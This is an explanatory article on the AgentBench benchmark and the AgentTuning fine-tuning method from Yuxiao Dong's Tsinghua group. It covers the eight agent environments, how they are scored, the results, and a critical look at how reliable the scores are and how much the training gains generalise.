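# AgentBench and AgentTuning: Yuxiao Dong's work on testing and training language models as agents

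## Yuxiao Dong's role and how AgentBench tests a model

AgentBench is a test of how well language models act as agents, and AgentTuning is a method of training them to do it better. Both came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2023, with the computer scientist Yuxiao Dong as a co-author. A language model is a program that produces a likely continuation of a given text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. A model becomes an agent when someone connects it to a system it can act on, called the environment, and gives it a goal that takes several rounds to reach. In each round, the model writes an action, such as a command for a Linux computer. The environment carries out the action, and the model receives the result as text before it chooses the next one. A trajectory is the full record of a run, including the instruction, the model's written reasoning, its actions and the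 results from the environment.

Most of the tests in use in 2023 could not measure this ability. MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, gives a model one try at each multiple-choice question. A model can do well on MMLU and still fail as an agent, because the exam never requires it to read the result of an earlier step or keep to a plan for twenty rounds. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *AgentBench* that existing tests for agents were a poor fit for language models. The text games allowed only a small, closed set of actions, while the richer simulators relied on images, which text-only models could not read. Most of these tests also covered only one environment.

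Dong is an associate professor of computer science at Tsinghua. According to his home page, *Yuxiao Dong*, he took his PhD at the University of Notre Dame and worked at Meta AI and Microsoft Research before joining the university. Much of his earlier research was on machine learning on graphs, which are networks of linked items. He is listed second to last among AgentBench's 22 authors and is one of its two corresponding authors, with Jie Tang, also of Tsinghua. The lead authors are Xiao Liu, Hao Yu and Hanchen Zhang. AgentTuning has seven authors, including Dong.

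Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that develops the GLM family of language models with Dong's group, paid for all the computing and model access for AgentBench. Liu and colleagues tested 29 models, including three from that partnership, so Zhipu had an interest in the ranking. One of the three came third, but the other two ranked near the bottom, so there is little sign that Zhipu gained from funding the work.

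Dong also discussed agents near the end of *The GLM LLMs* (Dong, 2023), the slides of a talk at the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI that dealt mostly with the GLM models. He complained that the field had no standard tasks for agents and no comparison that covered many models. He described real-world missions as having high-level goals and many turns of interaction, and as requiring planning and reasoning. He wrote that evaluating agents properly on such missions requires diverse environments, numerical results and one style of prompting for all models.

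The same slides list ways the models of the time failed. Some wrote actions the environment did not allow. Some ignored useful information because the instructions and replies had grown too long for them. Others dropped their role partway through and began to apologize for being only a language model. Dong also asked whether training on code was the key to agent ability, since the group's coding model, CodeGeeX2, had done better than its general chat model, ChatGLM2. The answer in the published paper was more mixed.

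### The eight environments

Liu and colleagues treat each test as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of step-by-step decisions under incomplete information. It consists of a set of environment states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the next state for each state and action, a reward function R that scores the outcome, a set of possible instructions U, and a set of observations O. "Partially observable" means that the model receives only the text that the environment returns, not the state itself. For example, an agent looking for soap in a simulated bathroom finds out what a cabinet holds by opening it.

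Five of the eight environments are new: the operating system, the database, the knowledge graph, the card game and the lateral thinking puzzles. The other three adapt published work. The new environments also include some older material, as the database questions come from five earlier datasets and the card game comes from a 2021 Tsinghua competition. The eight environments contain 1,014 test tasks in total. Running them all takes about 11,000 calls to a model, roughly as many as MMLU needs.

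In the operating system environment, the model works at the terminal of an Ubuntu Linux machine. The machine runs in a Docker container, an isolated software environment that the test program creates anew for each task. The model can run any bash command or say that it has finished. Some of the 144 tasks are questions with a definite answer. Others require a change to the system, such as making all files in a directory read-only except the user's own. A series of small scripts then checks the answer or the state of the machine, and the task counts as solved only if every check passes. People wrote or collected about half of the tasks. Eight annotators with a programming background picked hard problems from 6,000 on the forum Stack Overflow, spending about two hours per problem. GPT-4 generated most of the rest, and the researchers kept those that passed automatic tests.

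The database environment has 300 tasks on a real MySQL database. Each round, the model writes one statement in SQL, the standard language for querying and changing databases, and gets back the raw output. If the task is a question, the final answer must match the reference exactly, except for the order of items and the way numbers are written. If the task is to insert or update data, the test program computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole table, and compares it with the hash of the correctly changed table, so the model fails if even one cell is wrong.

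In the 150 knowledge graph tasks, the model answers questions using Freebase, a database of more than 45 million entities and 3 billion facts. Freebase is too large to fit in a prompt, so the model explores it through seven tools. One tool lists an entity's relations, and another follows a relation to the entities it connects to. The rest intersect two sets, count a set, list numerical attributes, or pick the member with the highest or lowest value. To find out who designed a type of rocket engine, the model might collect all engines with a gas-generator cycle, collect all that burn kerosene, intersect the two sets, and follow the relation to the designer. Liu and colleagues kept only questions that need at least five tool calls, and the model may take at most 15 actions. Answers are scored by F1, which measures their overlap with the reference answers and falls when correct answers are missing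 or wrong ones are added.

The card game, Aquawar, supplies 20 test matches. Each side has four fish with 400 health points and special abilities. On its turn the model names a fish, chooses an ordinary attack or a special skill, and picks a target; in one of two versions of the game it also guesses the hidden identities of the enemy fish. The opponent is a simple program, and a model that cannot produce a legal move in five attempts loses the match. The main text of the paper gives the measure as the win rate, but the formula in the appendix is

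reward = 0.7 × win rate + 0.3 × damage rate,

where the damage rate compares the damage a model inflicted with total health. A model can therefore score something here without winning a match.

In a lateral thinking puzzle, the player hears an odd story and must work out what really happened by asking questions that can be answered only "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". AgentBench has 50 of these puzzles, with OpenAI's language model gpt-3.5-turbo as host and judge. It broke the true story behind each puzzle into key points in advance. One story, about people who count the stairs of an abandoned building at night and return the next day to find no stairs, has five. During the game, gpt-3.5-turbo answers the player's questions, turns the answered questions into statements, and checks whether they contain a key point. The player's score is the share of key points it reaches. Liu and colleagues compared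 this automatic judging with human judging and found it about as good for the main score, though sometimes too lenient on two secondary measures, especially with open models (models whose weights anyone can download). gpt-3.5-turbo is also one of the models being tested, which makes it an awkward choice of judge.

The household environment comes from ALFWorld, a text simulation of rooms and objects. The model is given a goal, such as "put a clean soapbar in countertop", and picks actions from a list to reach it. It might go to a cabinet, open it, take an object or clean it. A task counts as solved if the simulator registers the goal before the actions run out, and three identical outputs in a row count as failure. The test has 50 of these tasks, the longest in the set at an estimated 35 rounds each.

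Web shopping uses WebShop, a simulated store with about a million products scraped from Amazon. The model can search for keywords or click a button on the page, and the run ends when it clicks "buy now" or exceeds the round limit. The 200 tasks earn partial credit:

reward = (matching attributes + matching options + 1 if the price is within the limit) ÷ (wanted attributes + wanted options + 1) × type factor.

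The type factor is 1 for the right sort of product and can be as low as 0 for something unrelated. If a customer wants a product with two particular attributes, in a particular size, for under 70 dollars, then a product of the right type, size and price that has only one of the two attributes scores (1 + 1 + 1) ÷ (2 + 1 + 1), or 0.75.

Web browsing, the last of the eight, draws 100 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of recordings of people carrying out tasks on real websites. A small language model first narrows each page down to ten candidate elements. The model under test then receives them five at a time as a multiple-choice question, picks one, and chooses whether to click it, type into it or select an option. A step succeeds if both the element and the operation match what the human did. The score is the share of successful steps, which is more lenient than counting completed tasks. At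 the time, even the best models completed only a single-digit percentage of whole tasks.

### One run, step by step

The prompt for the operating system tasks includes a worked example, so each model sees one finished run before its own problem arrives. The problem in the example is to say how many files are in the directory /etc. The agent first writes a thought, that it needs to print all the files, and then an action, the command `ls /etc`. The terminal returns a list of names that breaks off because it is too long. In the next thought the agent notes the cut and decides to have the machine do the counting. Its action is `ls -1 /etc | wc -l`, which prints one name per line and counts the lines. The terminal returns 220, and the agent commits 220 as its answer. (Strictly speaking, this command counts subdirectories as well as files, so the example takes "files" loosely.)

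When a model submits an answer to a test task, a series of scripts checks it. The first script receives the answer, and each later one receives the answer plus the output of the scripts before it. Tasks that change something on the machine have no answer to compare, so the scripts inspect the machine instead.

Every turn in the example pairs one thought with one action, and Liu and colleagues use much the same pattern throughout the test. They adapted it from ReAct, an earlier method of mixing written reasoning with actions. The written thought is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The researchers left out more elaborate methods that already existed, such as sampling several answers and taking a vote, or letting the model reflect on a failed attempt and try again, because they considered plain chain-of-thought the cheapest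 and most common way to deploy an agent. The scores therefore show how a model performs with very little added help.

AgentBench also sets the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or a piece of one). This makes results easier to reproduce, but it also means that each score is based on a single attempt per task.

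In long runs, the conversation can outgrow what a model can read, so the test program shortens it. Before each turn, the program estimates the length of the history, counting a word of n letters as n/6 tokens, rounded up. If the total exceeds 3,500 tokens, it keeps the first message, which contains the task, and removes the oldest exchanges after it until the rest fits. It then adds a notice with the number of missing messages. The limit is the same for all models, including those that could read far more. This may matter a good deal in a household task of 35 rounds, where an agent can lose the record of a cabinet it searched early on and search it again.

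Liu and colleagues sort the way a run stops into five types.

- **Completed**: the run came to a normal end. The result may still be wrong.
- **Context limit exceeded**: the history was too long for the model despite the cut. This happened only with two older OpenAI models that could read 2,048 tokens.
- **Invalid format**: the model did not write its output in the required form. GPT-4 once met a database task with a textbook explanation of the SQL command for updating a table, leaving out both the "Action" label and a usable statement.
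- **Invalid action**: the form was right, but the environment did not permit the action, for instance because a parameter was wrong.
- **Task limit exceeded**: the model used up its rounds, or repeated itself for many rounds, without solving the task.

The distinction helps explain a low score. A model can fail the database task because it cannot write SQL, or because it knows the right SQL but leaves out a label. The type of ending is the only way to tell these failures apart.

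### From eight scores to one

A plain average of the eight task scores would favor whichever tasks give high numbers. On web shopping, where partial credit is easy to earn, the average model scored 30.7, while on the puzzles it scored 3.5. Liu and colleagues therefore divide each task score by a reference average for that task before they take the mean:

overall score = (1/8) × the sum over all eight tasks of (task score ÷ reference average)

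The reference averages come from the first 27 models tested. They stay fixed so that adding a model does not change the other models' scores. The researchers added the last two of the 29 models, Claude 3 Opus and GLM-4, after setting the averages. The calculation for GPT-4 is as follows.

| Environment | Test tasks | GPT-4's score | Reference average | Score ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 144 | 42.4 | 10.8 | 3.93 |
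| Database | 300 | 32.0 | 13.0 | 2.46 |
| Knowledge graph | 150 | 58.8 | 13.9 | 4.23 |
| Card game | 20 | 74.5 | 12.0 | 6.21 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 50 | 16.6 | 3.5 | 4.74 |
| Household | 50 | 78.0 | 13.0 | 6.00 |
| Web shopping | 200 | 61.1 | 30.7 | 1.99 |
| Web browsing | 100 | 29.0 | 11.6 | 2.50 |

The last column adds up to 32.06, and dividing by eight gives GPT-4's overall score, 4.01. The score is relative to the average of the 27 reference models, many of them small and weak, rather than out of 10 or 100. A score of 1 equals that average, so 4.01 means GPT-4 did about four times as well.

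Dividing by the average solves the problem of the easy tasks but gives hard ones a lot of weight. One more point on the puzzles raises the overall score by 1 ÷ (8 × 3.5), or about 0.036. One more point on web shopping raises it by 1 ÷ (8 × 30.7), or about 0.004, so a puzzle point counts about 8.8 times as much. The gap per task is wider because there are 50 puzzles and 200 shopping tasks. Going from nothing to a full solution on one puzzle adds about 0.071, while going from nothing to a perfect purchase adds about 0.002. The puzzles are the environment where each point counts most, and also the one where another language model does the judging.

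## What AgentBench found and how far its scores can be trusted

GPT-4's overall score of 4.01 was the highest of the 29 models. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus came second with 3.11 and GLM-4 third with 2.89. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, or GPT-3.5, came sixth with 2.32. All four are API models, available only through their owners' online services. GPT-4 led in six of the eight environments, and GPT-3.5 beat it in the other two, databases and web shopping. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the ranking is out of date.

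### The gap between open and API models

The best open model was CodeLlama-34B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with extra training on code. It scored 0.96, just below the average of the reference models, while even the weakest API model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, scored 1.25. The 19 open models averaged 0.51. The ten API models averaged 2.32, according to a chart in the paper. The text gives 2.15 because that average leaves out the two late additions, Claude 3 Opus and GLM-4.

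The gap is too wide to be due to chance, but openness may not be the cause. Liu and colleagues lacked the computing power to test open models with more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The API models may have been much larger, but their owners did not disclose their sizes. Among the open models, however, size helped less than one would expect. Llama-2-70B scored 0.78, while Llama-2-13B, with less than a fifth of the parameters, scored 0.77. This surprised the researchers, who reran the tests and got the same result. They suggest that the larger model was trained on too little text for its size, or learned less well to follow instructions, but they did not test either explanation.

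The gap between open models and closed ones, whose owners keep the weights private, has narrowed a great deal since then. CodeLlama-34B, released in August 2023, fell short of text-davinci-002, from early 2022, so the open models were well over a year behind on this test. In May 2026 the research organization Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag of the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 93 days on December 3.

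Those figures describe general capability, and the lag may be longer for agents on long tasks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence, because it has few such networks and could not tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to *The State of Open Source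 AI* (2026).

### How the runs failed

Liu and colleagues also recorded how each run stopped. For API models, 61.5% of runs ended normally, against 39.1% for open models. The pattern varies widely between environments, as these averages over 27 models show. (The rare runs that exceeded a model's context limit are left out.)

| Environment | Ended normally | Invalid format | Invalid action | Task limit exceeded |
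|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 23.9% |
| Database | 37.9% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67.9% |
| Card game | 51.2% | 38.5% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.5% |
| Household | 13.1% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 22.1% |
| Web shopping | 54.9% | 17.2% | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Web browsing | 56.6% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 35.0% |

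Much of this variation comes from the rules. Under the database prompt, a reply that matches none of the prescribed patterns fails immediately, and more than half of the runs ended that way. In the household tasks, models kept choosing actions that were not on the list. Most knowledge graph runs used up their 15 actions. Puzzle runs reached the task limit most often, but that means little because the player may not, under the prompt's rules, give up or declare the game over. A player who hasn't solved the puzzle has to keep asking questions until the rounds run out.

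A run can also end normally and still fail. In the operating system environment, three quarters of runs ended normally but the average success rate was only 10.8%, so most of the time the model stopped on its own and was wrong. Google's chat-bison-001 finished 62.5% of its runs normally, not far behind GPT-4's 71.9%, but its overall score was about a third of GPT-4's.

AgentBench attributes most failures to poor long-term reasoning, decision-making and instruction following. The evidence is most direct for instruction following, since format errors and invalid actions together ended 24.0% of open-model runs and 10.6% of API-model runs. The case for weak reasoning rests more on the runs that hit the task limit (36.9% for open models and 24.9% for API models) and on reading individual trajectories.

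Two of those trajectories come from the same household task, putting a clean bar of soap on the countertop. GPT-4 searched four cabinets, two sinks and the toilet without finding any soap, then wrote that the task had failed. The simulator returned "Nothing happens", which GPT-4 took as a hint that it had missed something. It checked the toilet again, then the countertop, where it found the soap. It cleaned the soap in a sink and put it back on the countertop.

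GPT-3.5 also began with a sensible plan. It opened cabinet 1, found a cloth, closed the cabinet and tried to examine cabinet 2. The reply was that cabinet 1 was closed. GPT-3.5 apologized and opened cabinet 1 again. It opened cabinet 1 five times in all and never reached another cabinet. The run ended after three identical outputs in a row.

Liu and colleagues think this pair shows the difference between a model that can revise its plan and one that loses track of it. That seems fair, but the test program may have contributed. When a model's reply in the household environment is in the wrong form, the program replaces it with the permitted action closest in wording. GPT-3.5 was at cabinet 1 and had not walked to cabinet 2, so the program may have changed its request to examine cabinet 2 into "examine cabinet 1", which would explain the baffling replies. GPT-4 benefited from a lenient rule.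 Its announcement of failure was not a permitted action either, but the household environment let the run continue, whereas an unrecognized action in the operating system environment ends it.

Getting stuck in this way was common. Runs that exceeded the task limit lasted 25.5 rounds on average, compared with about 8 for runs that ended normally. In more than 90% of the runs that exceeded the limit, at least two of the last ten responses were nearly the same, scoring 0.8 or more on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. The researchers looked only at the part of each run before the program began deleting old messages, so the deletions cannot be the cause.

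Still, the 90% figure probably overstates the problem. The outputs "ACTION: go to cabinet 3" and "ACTION: go to cabinet 4" share four of their five words and would score exactly 0.8, so an orderly kitchen search can look like repetition. GPT-4's successful search for the soap contains a pair like this near the end. The paper doesn't give a comparable figure for runs that ended normally, which would show how much of the repetition is harmless.

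### How much the scores can vary

Each model had one attempt at each task, and the paper gives no margins of error. For a success rate p on n tasks, the usual 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

GPT-4 solved 39 of the 50 household tasks, or 78%, with a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way, so its success rate on a large supply of similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. Claude 3 Opus solved 35, a difference that chance could easily produce. The card game scores are even less certain because they come from only 20 test matches. The gap between GPT-4 and the open models is too large to be explained by this uncertainty, but models ranked next to each other could easily swap places. Vicuna-13B, the second-best open model at 0.93, would have ranked above CodeLlama-34B if it had solved two more household tasks.

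More worryingly, scores also varied when the same group tested the same models again. In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran Llama 2 and the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on AgentBench tasks. Five environments had the same number of test tasks and the same measure in both papers. Each cell below gives the AgentBench score first and the AgentTuning score second.

| Environment | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-13B |
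|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 42.4 / 36.8 | 32.6 / 32.6 | 4.2 / 9.0 |
| Database | 32.0 / 33.7 | 36.7 / 15.0 | 11.7 / 1.3 |
| Knowledge graph | 58.8 / 52.1 | 25.9 / 27.2 | 3.6 / 0.0 |
| Household | 78.0 / 78.0 | 16.0 / 14.0 | 6.0 / 2.0 |
| Web shopping | 61.1 / 58.6 | 64.1 / 67.2 | 25.3 / 7.2 |

Most of the scores for the two OpenAI models agree fairly well between the papers, but GPT-3.5's database score is 36.7 in one and 15.0 in the other. Chance can't believably explain that gap over 300 tasks, so something in the prompt, the checking or the tasks must have changed between the runs, and neither paper says what. Using the lower figure would reduce GPT-3.5's overall score by about 0.21. Llama-2-13B also lost most of its points on databases and shopping, which matters because AgentTuning measures its improvement from the lower figures.

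Another weakness of the database tasks is that GPT-3.5, one of the models tested, wrote the insert and update tasks and rephrased the instructions. It scored 66% on updates against GPT-4's 32%, which accounts for its whole lead over GPT-4 on databases. To check for bias, Liu and colleagues had Claude 2 redo a small batch. GPT-4's update score rose to 66% and GPT-3.5's to 92%. Because GPT-3.5 still scored higher, they conclude that a large bias is unlikely. But GPT-4's score doubled when a different model prepared the tasks, so the absolute numbers depend heavily on the wording.

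Claude 2's score of 0.0 on web browsing in the main table looks like a malfunction, because the previous Claude version scored 25.0 and Claude 3 Opus scored 26.0. A mismatch with the answer format seems more likely than a total inability to pick elements on a web page. With the previous version's browsing score, Claude 2 would have scored about 2.76 overall instead of 2.49.

Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions that help sort these problems. Task validity means that a model should succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the test should report a success if and only if the model did the task. AgentBench's database environment falls short of task validity when a model that knows the right SQL fails because of a missing label. Its web browsing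 environment falls short of outcome validity because a step counts as wrong whenever the model picks a different element from the human, even if both would have worked.

The second problem also affects the puzzles, because their judge, GPT-3.5, is sometimes too lenient on the secondary measures. Liu and colleagues don't report how often it agrees with human judges on the main score. They planned to train a dedicated model as host. Scripts that inspect the result directly, like those in the operating system environment, are probably more reliable. *EnvOS* (2026), a paper on testing agents that use computers, cites a project called Open Computer in which fixed checks agreed with human verdicts better than a model judge did. It also cites Zhu and colleagues, who found that flaws in task setup and scoring can change measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms, enough to turn a score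 of 20 into 40.

### Code training and alignment data

AgentBench also makes two claims about what produces a good agent, both based on comparisons between a few open models. The first addresses Dong's question of whether training on code is the key. It compares Llama 2 with CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code. At 13 billion parameters, CodeLlama scored 43.8 on web shopping, compared with 25.3 for Llama 2, but 0.0 on the card game, compared with 26.4 for Llama 2. Liu and colleagues conclude that code training helps with tasks that follow a fixed procedure but may harm general reasoning. The shopping prompt includes a worked example that a model can copy almost step by step, while the card game requires the model to read the position and plan against an opponent.

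The 7-billion-parameter versions show the same pattern, which lends some support. The researchers also say that CodeLlama does worse than Llama 2 in the operating system environment, but the evidence is thin. At 13 billion parameters, CodeLlama solved 5 of the 144 tasks and Llama 2 solved 6. At 7 billion, CodeLlama solved one more task than Llama 2. The only substantial difference is between CodeLlama-34B, which solved 4 tasks, and Llama-2-70B, which is twice its size and solved 14.

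The later AgentTuning runs weaken the comparison further. A model can earn up to 30 points in AgentBench's card game through damage alone, so Llama-2-13B could have scored 26.4 without winning. When Zeng and colleagues measured its success rate on 200 test items, the result was 0.0. Its shopping score fell by 18.1 points between the two papers, almost as much as the 18.5-point advantage that AgentBench attributes to code training.

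The other claim is that high-quality alignment data makes better agents. Alignment here means the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant that follows instructions. Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-13B start from the same raw model. Vicuna was trained on users' conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while Meta aligned Llama 2 itself. Vicuna scored 0.93 overall and Llama 2 scored 0.77.

That lead depends on the puzzles. Vicuna scored 8.0 on them and Llama 2 scored 0, and because puzzle points are weighted so heavily, this adds 0.29 to Vicuna's overall score, which is more than its lead. Without the puzzles, Llama 2 would be ahead by 0.88 to 0.74. If the card game, where Llama 2 has an outsized advantage, is also left out, Vicuna leads again by 0.86 to 0.66. Vicuna does better in five of the eight environments, so the claim may well be true. But the puzzle result is a concern because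 GPT-3.5 judges the puzzles and Vicuna was trained partly on GPT-3.5's conversations.

Even if the scores were perfectly stable, these comparisons could not isolate a cause. Meta tuned the Llama 2 models in the test for chat and the CodeLlama models for following instructions, using different methods. A difference between them could come from the training on code, the later tuning, or how well either model fits the prompt. Vicuna and Llama 2 differ in the amount of alignment data and the training method, as well as in the quality of the data. A better experiment would train copies of one model on data that differ in a single respect and test each copy several times. Zeng and colleagues came closer to this when they trained Llama 2 with and without records of successful agent runs.

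## How AgentTuning trained open models to act as agents

With AgentTuning, the Tsinghua group tried to narrow the gap between open and API models that AgentBench had measured. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 attempt thousands of agent tasks, kept the runs that succeeded, and used them to fine-tune open models, which means training finished models further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They started from the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, rather than the group's own GLM models. They named the successful runs AgentInstruct and the resulting models AgentLM, and released both.

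### Collecting successful runs

Six of AgentBench's eight environments supplied tasks for training. The card game and the puzzles supplied none.

| Source of tasks | Tasks | Runs kept | Share kept | Average rounds per kept run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 954 | 336 | 35.2% | 13.5 |
| Web shopping | 1,485 | 351 | 23.6% | 3.7 |
| Web browsing | 23,378 | 122 | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| Knowledge graph | 2,501 | 324 | 13.0% | 6.0 |
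| Operating system | 647 | 195 | 30.1% | 3.9 |
| Database, invented tasks | 1,074 | 178 | 16.6% | 2.1 |
| Database, adapted questions | 5,302 | 360 | 6.8% | 2.0 |
| Total | 35,341 | 1,866 | 5.3% | 5.2 |

Four of the environments came with training tasks separate from the test tasks. The database and operating system environments had none, so the researchers made some. For the database, they used BIRD, an existing collection of questions paired with correct SQL queries, in two ways. Sometimes they ran the correct query, took its output as the answer, and asked GPT-4 only to write the thoughts that might have led there. Every run made this way has exactly two rounds. To get more variety, they also gave GPT-4 only the question, let it work on the database, and kept the run if its result matched that of the correct query. BIRD contains only questions that read data, so GPT-4 invented further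 tasks that insert, update or delete data.

The researchers also used GPT-4 to generate the operating system tasks. Each task included a problem, a script to set up the machine, a sample solution and a way to check the answer. They then ran a second copy of GPT-4 on the problem and kept the run if its answer agreed with the sample solution. This method is cheap and easy to repeat for new environments, but a wrong run can pass if both copies make the same mistake.

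GPT-4 attempted the tasks in AgentBench's format, with a worked example at the start and a thought before each action. GPT-3.5 did part of the web browsing to save money. The researchers kept only runs with a reward of 1, which meant complete success, except in web browsing, where they accepted a reward of two thirds because too few runs would otherwise have qualified. Web browsing made up two thirds of all the tasks but only 122 of the runs they kept. The overall share kept was 5.3%, or 14.6% excluding web browsing.

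To test the filter, Zeng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on filtered and unfiltered data. Filtering raised the overall score from 1.34 to 1.96 on held-in tasks, which come from environments that also supplied training data. On held-out tasks, from environments that supplied none, the score rose from 0.47 to 0.65. Both scores are weighted averages, as in AgentBench. Training on failed runs seems to hurt performance, even though including them provides more data.

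The method is still in use. *SETA* (2026), a project on training agents for terminal tasks, collected 1,488 runs from the open model Kimi-K2.5 and fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B on the 1,112 that earned full reward.

Zeng and colleagues describe AgentTuning as "the very first attempt" to fine-tune language models on trajectories from multiple agent tasks. That is true only on a narrow reading of "multiple agent tasks", because Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023) had published similar work, *FireAct*, earlier the same month. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on successful GPT-4 runs from three sets of questions, and Llama 2 on runs from one of them. But the agent always answered questions using a single tool, Google search. Adding the second and third sets left GPT-3.5's score on the first unchanged at 39.2%. AgentTuning was new in the range of its environments, which included a simulated kitchen and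 a database.

### Mixing in ordinary conversations

AgentInstruct makes up only a fifth of the training mixture. The rest comes from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had with OpenAI's models and chose to share. Zeng and colleagues took 57,096 English conversations with GPT-3.5 and 3,670 with GPT-4, and drew on the GPT-4 ones more heavily because they considered them better. The training minimizes

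loss = −[η × E_agent(log π(y | x)) + (1 − η) × E_general(log π(y | x))].

Here x is the instruction and the history so far, y is the recorded response, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to that response. E_agent and E_general are averages over the two kinds of data, and η is the share of agent data, set to 0.2. (The published equation lacks the minus sign needed if the loss is to be minimized.) Training makes the recorded responses more probable, with one fifth of the weight on agent runs. Because there are so few agent runs, training uses each one about eight times as often as an average conversation.

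The loss covers only the model's own output. The instruction and the environment's replies serve as context, so the model learns to write a command but not to predict what the terminal will print. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) question this standard practice in *Don't Mask the Environment*. They trained a model to predict the replies as well as its own output. After fine-tuning, it did about as well as a model trained the usual way, but it did better on terminal tasks once both had gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

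Zeng and colleagues chose η by training the 7B model with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and picking the one with the best held-out score. The models never trained on the held-out tasks, but using those tasks to choose η biases the 7B result slightly in the mixture's favor.

### Which data produced the gains

The six held-out tasks are doing science experiments in a text world (ScienceWorld), completing small computer tasks (MiniWoB++), using realistic websites (WebArena), answering questions from Wikipedia (HotpotQA), planning tool calls without seeing their results (ReWOO), and playing AgentBench's card game. The general tasks are four common tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and conversation.

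Training raised the 70B model's held-in score from 0.27 to 2.55, close to GPT-4's 2.75. Its held-out score rose from 0.51 to 1.40, just short of GPT-3.5's 1.49. Its general score, which is an average, rose only from 0.95 to 0.96, but mathematics improved by 5.0 points and knowledge fell by 2.6. The 13B model's general score fell by 7%.

Part of the 70B model's reported 176% gain on held-out tasks comes from an oddly low baseline score. Llama-2-70B scored 0.7 on MiniWoB++, while the 13B version scored 19.6. If the 70B model had matched the 13B model there, its baseline held-out score would have been about 0.61 and the gain about 130%.

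The claim in the paper's title is that AgentTuning gives models "generalized agent abilities". The best test of it is an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient at a time. These are the held-out scores:

| Training data | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 2 chat) | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| General conversations only | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Agent runs only | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
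| Mixture (AgentLM) | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.40 |

At 7B and 13B, general conversations account for nearly all of the improvement. The mixture of agent data and general conversations scored 0.03 higher than conversations alone at 7B and 0.03 lower at 13B, and neither difference means much. The paper reports both 0.65 and 0.67 for the same 7B model, and the 7B mixture was the best of eleven settings on these same tasks. Agent data clearly helped with unseen environments only at 70B, where general conversations alone still produced about half of the total gain (0.47 of 0.89).

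Zeng and colleagues acknowledge the pattern and suggest that agent skills may generalize only above a certain model size. That may be right, but the evidence comes from one model at one size, and they did not repeat the training to see how much the results vary.

Another group's comparison points the same way. Song, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBank*, tested AgentLM on five held-out tasks of their own. At 13B, AgentLM averaged 23.3, while Vicuna, which was trained on shared conversations and no agent runs, averaged 25.6. At 7B, AgentLM averaged 21.9 and Vicuna 14.6, but most of that lead came from one test of Linux commands, which closely resembles the operating system tasks in AgentLM's training data.

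Training on agent data alone badly hurt the small models. The 7B model's held-out score fell to 0.09, well below that of Llama 2 without this training, and its general score fell from 0.63 to 0.22. The 70B model's held-out score still rose from 0.51 to 0.87.

### Latent ability or familiar tasks

Zeng and colleagues think that Llama 2 could already act as an agent and that training "activated" this ability. Their main evidence is an analysis of errors in the household, shopping and knowledge graph tasks. Llama 2 often repeated itself or chose invalid actions, and AgentLM made these errors much less often. In one knowledge graph task, Llama-2-70B got an error message from a tool and asked the user to implement the missing function, while AgentLM-70B wrote the correct call.

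All three of these environments supplied training data, however, so the errors may have become rarer only because the models learned the rules and formats of those environments. Experiments with very little data give better support for the idea of latent ability. In *LIMI* (2025), fine-tuning on just 78 examples raised the large open model GLM-4.5 from 45.1 to 73.5 on AgencyBench, another test of agents. Seventy-eight examples can hardly teach a model to plan from scratch. But Chen, Shu and colleagues found that small Llama models needed about 500 runs to learn even the format of thoughts and actions, and that 200 were not enough. Latent ability seems a fair description of the 70B results, but it does not fit the 7B and 13B results, where training on agent runs alone made the models worse at anything new.

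Zeng and colleagues checked whether the training data contained the test tasks by looking for matching stretches of ten tokens, allowing up to four mismatches. They counted a test item as "dirty" if such matches covered more than 80% of it. They found 7 dirty items among 1,021, six of them household tasks and one a shopping task. For example, the test task "cool some mug and put it in coffeemachine" differs by one word from a training task to heat the mug instead.

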